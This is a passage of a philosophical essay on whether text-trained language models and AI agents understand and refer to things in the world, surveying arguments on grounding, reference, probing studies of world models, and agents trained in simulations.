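The case for crediting Claude with some understanding rests on what it can do beyond producing valid steps. Mathematicians judge one another's understanding largely by whether someone can say where a proof uses a certain assumption, what goes wrong without it, and whether the same idea would work on a similar problem. They do this without inspecting anyone's neurons. If an AI system regularly does these things on problems that are new to it, it seems arbitrary to say that it only appears to understand, unless one already thinks, as Searle did, that no program could understand anything.

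The 250,000 pages are the best evidence on the other side. Someone who understood the proof could presumably explain its main idea in an hour. This isn't conclusive, since there may be no short version, and Claude may follow long arguments more easily than people do. But in that case its understanding would be more like that of the person with the calculator, on an enormous scale. The way Claude describes its own addition is less worrying than it looks, because an explanation of a proof has to show why the theorem is true and needn't report how anyone found it. Mathematicians leave out their false starts when they publish, and readers can check the explanation for themselves.

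The Goldbach searcher does worse on all of this than Claude, and its isolation has very little to do with it. It cannot judge which approaches are promising or explain what a lemma is for, and it would stop at any proof, whether a few lines long or a billion. Someone could build a better sealed system, one that found general methods, reused them on new problems and looked for shorter proofs of its earlier results. That system might come to understand a good deal about primes, though nobody outside would learn anything from it.

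## The environment: text-trained models, agents and simulated worlds

A sealed system can study primes without any contact with them, but thinking about apples seems to require some link to apples. A language model has an indirect link. People see and eat apples and write about them, engineers collect the writing, and training adjusts the model until it predicts that writing well.

In *pre-training*, a model learns from text in which people recorded what they saw. Software splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a *vector*. The model uses these vectors to estimate which token comes next, and the software adjusts the model to make the right token more likely. In *post-training*, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Many models then get tools, such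 as web search or a camera, that let them look things up and act.

Two sentences help to compare philosophers' positions on this. The first, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", is false, because Kurt Gödel proved that, not Giuseppe Peano, after whom the Peano axioms are named. The second, "The apple will float", is a model's reply to a woman who has typed that she is about to drop an apple into a bucket of water. It is true, because apples contain a lot of air. But if a model's words refer to nothing, neither sentence is true or false until somebody interprets it.

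### The octopus on the cable

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and starts answering the castaways itself.

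Bender and Koller thought the octopus would eventually give itself away, for example by having no sensible answer when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and models now handle much harder ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore change the story so that the castaways never notice the octopus. Many people will still feel that its signals mean something only to the castaways, but without the failed prediction the argument depends almost entirely on that feeling.

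The example also confuses knowing about coconuts with knowing that a certain signal has to do with them. Veined octopuses carry coconut shells around and hide in them, so this one may know coconuts quite well, even though it doesn't know the signal is connected to them. A language model is in nearly the opposite position, since it has learned many connections between the word "coconut" and other words but has never encountered a coconut.

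Stevan Harnad had described a similar problem in 1990. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. Harnad asked how symbols could ever get a meaning of their own this way, and called this the *symbol grounding problem*.

### Words that come with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a speaker can refer to a thing without having experienced it. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read one short article about Peano, which wrongly says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. When Luke texts this to a friend, he says something false about Peano, even though the only substantive thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. By contrast, ants that traced the same words in the sand by chance would not have said anything.

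Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano through a chain of speakers of the kind Kripke described. Luke could be wrong that Peano's contemporaries used the name. If they had all called him Georg Kreisel, and people had only later begun to call him Peano, Luke would still be talking about the same man.

Suppose a model trains on the same article and produces the same sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that its input was more than a string of shapes, because the words already had a history of use, whether or not the model can find out about it. The important question is then whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name. They leave this open but think the ordinary way models converse counts in favour of its belonging.

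If the model does belong, the account handles both test sentences well. "Peano" refers to Peano, so the first sentence is false. "Apple" refers to apples because people have used the word for apples. "The apple" refers to the one beside the bucket because the woman mentioned it and the model continues her use.

But Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer, and set aside whether the model itself does. Even if they are right, a model might produce true sentences about apples without thinking at all, like the recording of a grandmaster's commentary.

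Their last example is closer to a case of thinking. Izzy has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, with only a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and can also repeat the mistake about Peano. Most people would accept that Izzy means Peano, which is good evidence that reference doesn't require working senses. It is weaker evidence about models, because Izzy has a human brain and presumably wants to get out.

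### Whether the speaker has to mean it

Mandelkern and Linzen concede that a speaker may need a minimal intention to use a word the way other people use it. Children have this intention without thinking about it, but it is unclear whether models have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models lack it and that their words therefore mean nothing.

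In one example, Sita sees something stuck in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal, but everybody else can see that it is the kind used to hit balls. Her listeners will take her to mean the sports equipment, and on that reading what she said is true. Yet most people would judge that she said something false, so her intention seems to settle what "bat" meant. Kripke's chains of names also depend on intention. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, the name doesn't refer to the emperor when the owner calls the aardvark.

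Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't require Sita to think about her own intentions. An implicit intention, on their account, is an internal representation that explains what she says. She has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and the animal concept led her to speak. They give several reasons why a model has nothing like this:

- The software that makes tokens splits text by how often sequences of letters occur, which often doesn't match the units that carry meaning.
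- The word "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about caves or cricket.
- Training rewards the model only for predicting tokens.
- The choice of each token is partly random, so a model can give contradictory answers to the same question on different occasions.

The point about the vector is true only of the first step of processing. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) contrasts language models with older static word vectors, which give "sharp" the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Language models represent a word's relations in context, so their later vectors for "bat" can differ between a passage about caves and one about cricket. A model can likewise distinguish the fruit in the woman's bucket from the company that makes phones.

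There is also evidence that such internal states explain what a model says. In the Anthropic study that traced how Claude adds, the researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A representation of Texas became active, although the question didn't mention Texas, and Claude answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with one of California, Claude answered "Sacramento". This looks a lot like an implicit intention as Hattiangadi and Schoubye define it.

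They could reply that a vector can be interpreted in endlessly many ways, so nothing makes this one a representation of Texas. That may be so, but this is the general problem of interpretation again, which also applies to the cells in Sita's brain.

In their strongest attempt to separate models from people, they imagine a language called English*, which has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. They argue that a model trained on English* could have exactly the same internal numbers as one trained on English, so meaning makes no difference to what a model produces. But people who speak English* would still write about the world around them, so if "apple" meant *kettle*, they would write that apples boil. The text would stay the same only if someone exchanged all the meanings as carefully as in Putnam's example of cats and cherries. Even then, the result would resemble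 Twin Earth, and nobody concludes from that example that the two men mean nothing by "water".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn things from models. On their view, the woman pretends that a competent speaker wrote "The apple will float", gives it the meaning that makes it most useful, and gains a true belief. They call this *ersatz* meaning. Ersatz meaning explains how she can use the sentence, but it doesn't explain very well why models' sentences are so regularly true on the interpretation readers find most natural.

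### The view that only people refer

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy raise an internalist objection to Mandelkern and Linzen. They hold that words prompt us to use our own concepts, and that people, rather than words, refer to things. Luke's text and the ants' trail give his friend exactly the same marks to read, so the difference is in the friend, who suspects that Luke meant something.

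They also think names like "Peano" are unusually favourable examples. It isn't obvious what "love" or "democracy" would lead back to. "Here" and "now" depend on where and when somebody is speaking, and a model running in several data centres at once has no single location for "here" to refer to.

The objection about "here" is a good one against a model with no particular location, but it hardly affects the test sentences. "Peano" doesn't depend on where the speaker is, and the woman's message already makes clear which apple is meant. The objection about "democracy" is less convincing. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, people also learn such words through what others say and do, rather than from contact with particular buildings or documents.

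Baggio and Murphy then imagine a model trained only on pictures of ant trails that happen to spell English sentences. Even if the model became as fluent as one trained on Wikipedia, they think it would obviously teach us nothing about reference. But Mandelkern and Linzen would also deny that this model refers, because the ants' trails have no historical connection to Peano. The example therefore supports Mandelkern and Linzen's claim that history matters.

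Baggio and Murphy see a practical problem with denying reference altogether. Peano taught in Turin, so if a model produces "Peano taught in Bologna", people need to be able to call the sentence false, and not only false on one reader's interpretation. One idea they consider is to count the characters a model plays, rather than the model itself, as members of our community. This fits how people talk to chatbots, but makes it even less clear what would be doing the thinking.

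Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that words can inherit reference but thinks this leaves too much unexplained. "Paris" has one history that leads to the French capital and another that leads to a town in Texas, but these histories don't explain how a model distinguishes the two when it answers a question. Rhee proposes that reference works through a *referential profile*, an organised set of descriptions, inferences, uses and corrections that lets speakers settle on the same thing. On this view, a model stores many overlapping profiles in its numbers, and the context brings out the relevant one.

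If somebody answers the false sentence with "No, that was Gödel", a model with a good profile of Peano will withdraw the claim and keep talking about Peano. Its profile of apples will connect floating with bobbing for apples and with the air inside them. A profile therefore lets the model do more with a name than a bare chain of words would. But it can't replace the chain, because Luke is still talking about Peano even though his profile of Peano fits Gödel better.

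### States that training kept for a reason

Coelho Mollo and Millière focus more on a model's internal states than on its words, which makes their account more relevant to thinking. They distinguish five things that people call "grounding" and argue that only *referential* grounding, a representation's connection to what it represents, solves Harnad's problem. For example, linking the word "football" to a stored image of a kick doesn't solve it, because the image also needs a connection to real kicks.

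They set two conditions for a state to represent something:

1. The state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes.
2. Evolution, learning or training kept the state *because* it carried that information.

This account is based on function, like Millikan's treatment of the frog. Text can satisfy the condition about information. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it, and Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a model as another link in this kind of chain of communication.

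The condition about selection is harder to meet, since predicting the next token seems to have more to do with text than with apples. The argument that models meet it relies mainly on post-training. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the more accurate one. Training then strengthens whichever states helped to produce accurate answers, and accuracy depends on facts outside the text. A state that helps the model answer correctly whether apples float has therefore acquired the function of tracking a fact about apples. If the model's answer is that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, some of its states have failed to perform their function, so the mistake doesn't depend on how a reader interprets the sentence.

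More tentatively, they suggest that pre-training can sometimes be enough. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking what the text describes. Othello-GPT, which was trained on lists of moves, tracked the board in this way. They expect this kind of tracking only in limited areas, because most text follows much looser rules than a list of moves.

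Grindrod objected that a fairly small adjustment at the end of training can't make the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing, since the model was already impressive before it. The reply is that being impressive and having meaning are separate matters, and that quite simple animals have meaningful states. That seems right, although it means that a fluent model straight out of pre-training might represent apples much less than its conversation suggests.

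A more serious objection is that a model's selection history gets its connection with the world from human raters, as Cojocariu argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*. A model that is wrong about apples only gets a lower score, whereas a frog goes hungry if it snaps at the wrong things. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a pre-trained model's states represent which words occur together, and that later training redirects them towards representing what people *believe*.

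If every judge had read Luke's article, training would have rewarded "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" and kept the states that produced it. Those states did their job only if the job was to match the judges' beliefs rather than to get Peano right. The frog's signal was indefinite in a similar way between "fly" and "food". The two jobs would seldom conflict for long over apples, because a judge who doubts that apples float can try it. Some training also leaves out the judges' opinions, for instance when a program checks whether a model's code runs. That gives the model a standard independent of anyone's beliefs, but mainly for facts about computers.

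### Places, dates and colours inside a model

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2024) looked for information about the world inside Llama-2, a family of text-trained language models from Meta. They gave the models the names of places and historical figures, and trained linear probes to predict each place's location and when each person had lived. On nearly 40,000 places around the world, the probes scored an *R²* of 0.88 to 0.91, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than guessing the average. Gurnee and Tegmark called what they found "the basic ingredients of a world model".

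Barenholtz repeated the test on static word vectors, which only summarise which words tend to occur near each other. The vector for a name was the average of the vectors for its words, and no network processed it. These averages still gave an *R²* of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for the year a person died. Another set of static vectors, with one for each Wikipedia article, did as well as the smallest version of Llama-2 on year of death. The language models did better than averaged words mostly at getting the right country or century. Within a country or century, neither kind of vector ordered places or death years very well.

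*How High Is 0.6?* looked at an even simpler explanation, the spelling of the names. A probe might learn that places ending in "-grad" tend to be in eastern Europe. Spelling accounted for half to two-thirds of the raw score for places in the world and in the United States. But the probes also recovered 63–77% of what spelling left unexplained, so the models had a good deal of information that wasn't in the names. The results were much weaker for New York City, where the smallest Llama-2 model scored only about 0.22. When Gurnee and Tegmark tested probes on boroughs they hadn't trained on, the probes did only slightly better than chance.

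So there is good evidence that these 2023 models contained rough information about where places are, but little evidence that they contained a street map.

Word associations can carry information about the world, although Barenholtz contrasts them with a model of it. According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), how often two place names occur together depends mostly on how far apart the places are, and the same is true of words for times. People in Lyon presumably write about Geneva more often than about Lima because it is nearer, so the association between "Lyon" and "Geneva" partly reflects distance. The paper proves that, in simple word-vector models, these patterns are enough to arrange repeating times in a circle, historical dates along a curve and places on a curved sheet. Larger models show similar arrangements.

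Barenholtz's results do more to weaken the inference from "a probe can read off the location" to "the model is thinking about the place". A file of static vectors can contain Lyon's location without thinking about Lyon, just as an atlas can. Experiments like the one with Texas and California are better evidence that a model uses its information, but Barenholtz leaves them out of the comparison.

A text-only model has never seen colour. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that the way language models arrange colour words corresponds to how similar the colours look to people, more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) gave models a few colour words and the numbers a screen uses to display them, then asked for the numbers of other colours. A right answer depends on what the colour is like, although both the question and the answer are text.

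### What a matching structure leaves open

Like any other structure, these arrangements don't determine by themselves what the states are about. If a model arranges the months in a circle, the same twelve points could also stand for the hours on a clock face.

In a working model, each point on the circle also connects to a word, and people have used the word "January" for one particular month, not for an hour. The circle helps explain how the model works out that March comes two months after January, and the history of the word helps explain why the model is working with months. Neither explanation can replace the other. If the model never used the circle to answer anything, the circle would be just a coincidence or a by-product.

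Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a *Swamp LLM*, an untrained model whose random starting numbers happen to be exactly those of a trained one. It would have the same internal structure, including the circle of months and the rough map, but no training history, and it would produce the same sentences about Peano. They deny that its states represent anything, though they think even brief further training could start to change that.

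This is harder to accept when the woman at the bucket tells Swamp LLM about her apple and it answers that the apple will float. Her message is the only one it has had from the world, but it was about this apple and affected the answer. As with Swampman, it seems reasonable to say that the model has no link to Peano but is already acquiring one to the apple.

### Cameras, robots and shopping

Most language models were once connected to the world only through text, but many now have cameras and some control robots. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither a camera nor control of a robot is necessary or sufficient for a model to refer to things in the world. For example, they doubt that CLIP, which learned to match photographs with their captions, represents apples, because its training rewarded only good matches.

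That verdict is hard to reconcile with what they say about text. If predicting moves can select for states that track an Othello board, matching captions to photographs should be able to select for states that track apples, since people tend to write "apple" under photographs of apples. A photograph is also a more direct effect of a particular apple than a sentence is.

Their point about robots is stronger. In a system called SayCan, a language model broke instructions down into steps that a robot could perform, but nobody trained the model further on whether the robot succeeded, so its states would have been the same if the robot had failed every time. RT-2, by contrast, learned from robot actions as well as from text and images. In a 2026 blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer systems of this kind, such as Google's Gemini Robotics.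 Training keeps some of these systems' states because they help the robot complete its tasks.

Suppose such a robot watches the woman drop her apple, predicts that it will float, and then reaches into the bucket for it. On a causal account, the robot seems to need nothing more for its state to be about that apple. The case is harder for an account based on selection, because the apple grew last month and training can't have selected a state for it. But training can select a general ability to keep track of whatever object is in view. The same is true of people, since neither evolution nor childhood prepared anyone for one particular kettle.

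An agent doesn't need a body to have links to its surroundings in both directions. If an agent orders six apples on a grocer's website, six apples are delivered. If the shop has run out, the website shows this, and the agent can order pears instead. Everything the agent receives and sends may be text, but some of that text places orders. Putnam's complaint about his conversing machine, that it has no entry or exit links, therefore doesn't apply to this agent. Someone who agrees with Searle will still deny that the agent understands what it is ordering.

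It is less clear which part of the system would be thinking about the apples. Thousands of agents may run on copies of the same model at once. An agent might write its order number in a file and finish, and the next day a new run of the model might read the file and ask where the apples are. The model's weights contain nothing about this order. If anything is thinking about it, the best candidate is the whole running agent, including its notes. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise this question without answering it. They also suggest that a model's states may not match human concepts. The agent's state might be less about *apples* than about *things to put in the basket*, though that could change if the agent had to handle a complaint about bruising.

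### An agent that has only known a simulation

Suppose a sealed computer simulates an orchard and an agent that has learned everything it knows there. Simulated apples float in the simulated pond because the program makes them less dense than water. The agent sees an apple about to fall into the pond and predicts that it will float. The agent has never encountered a real apple, so it might seem to be wrong about everything, as Fodor thought SHRDLU was about its blocks.

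David Chalmers argues for the opposite view in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003) and, at greater length, in *Reality+* (2022). He holds that someone who had always lived in a perfect simulation would have mostly true beliefs. That person's world would contain tables and trees made of bits. Discovering this would be like discovering that solid tables are mostly empty space, which was a surprise about what tables are like but didn't show that there are none.

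Chalmers agrees with Putnam that a word like "tree" would refer to something digital in a simulated world. But he thinks the meanings of words like "seven" and "computer" depend much more on structure than on surroundings, so they would be the same there as here. A simulated person could therefore think "I am in a computer simulation" and be right, which Putnam's argument about brains in a vat seems to rule out.

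On this view the agent has a true belief about a digital apple. One can agree without accepting everything Chalmers says about reality. The agent's states respond to certain data in the simulation, its actions change those data, and learning kept the states because they helped the agent deal with the data. That meets both the causal account and the account by function. The belief is about the digital apple, so it can be true even though a simulated apple isn't an apple and nobody can eat it. The orchard is much cruder than Chalmers's perfect simulation, and its apples have no cells or seeds, but the agent has no beliefs about cells or seeds that could be false.

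The agent and the orchard together form an isolated process, but the agent alone doesn't, because it exchanges signals with the orchard. An isolated process can therefore contain both a thinker and the environment it thinks about, much as the endless chess player contains both the player and the game, but no isolated process can contain the woman's apple.

The case is less clear if the agent starts out as a language model trained on human writing. Its word "apple" is then linked both to real apples, through the text, and to the data in the orchard. When it produces "The apple will float" beside the pond, it presumably means the digital apple in front of it, as a child who says "the horse fell over" may mean a toy. If it then produces "Apples grow in Kent", it more likely means real ones.

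Engineers often train robots in simulation and then transfer what they have learned to a real machine. Suppose they do this with the orchard agent, and it reaches for a real apple. If its state was about digital apples, it has made a mistake, like Putnam's traveller on Twin Earth. But the engineers built the orchard to prepare the agent for real fruit, and they would have thrown away a version that failed with it. If a state's function determines what it is about, that may be enough for the agent's state to have been about real apples before it met one. This argument would not apply to an agent in a sealed orchard that nobody ever meant to open.
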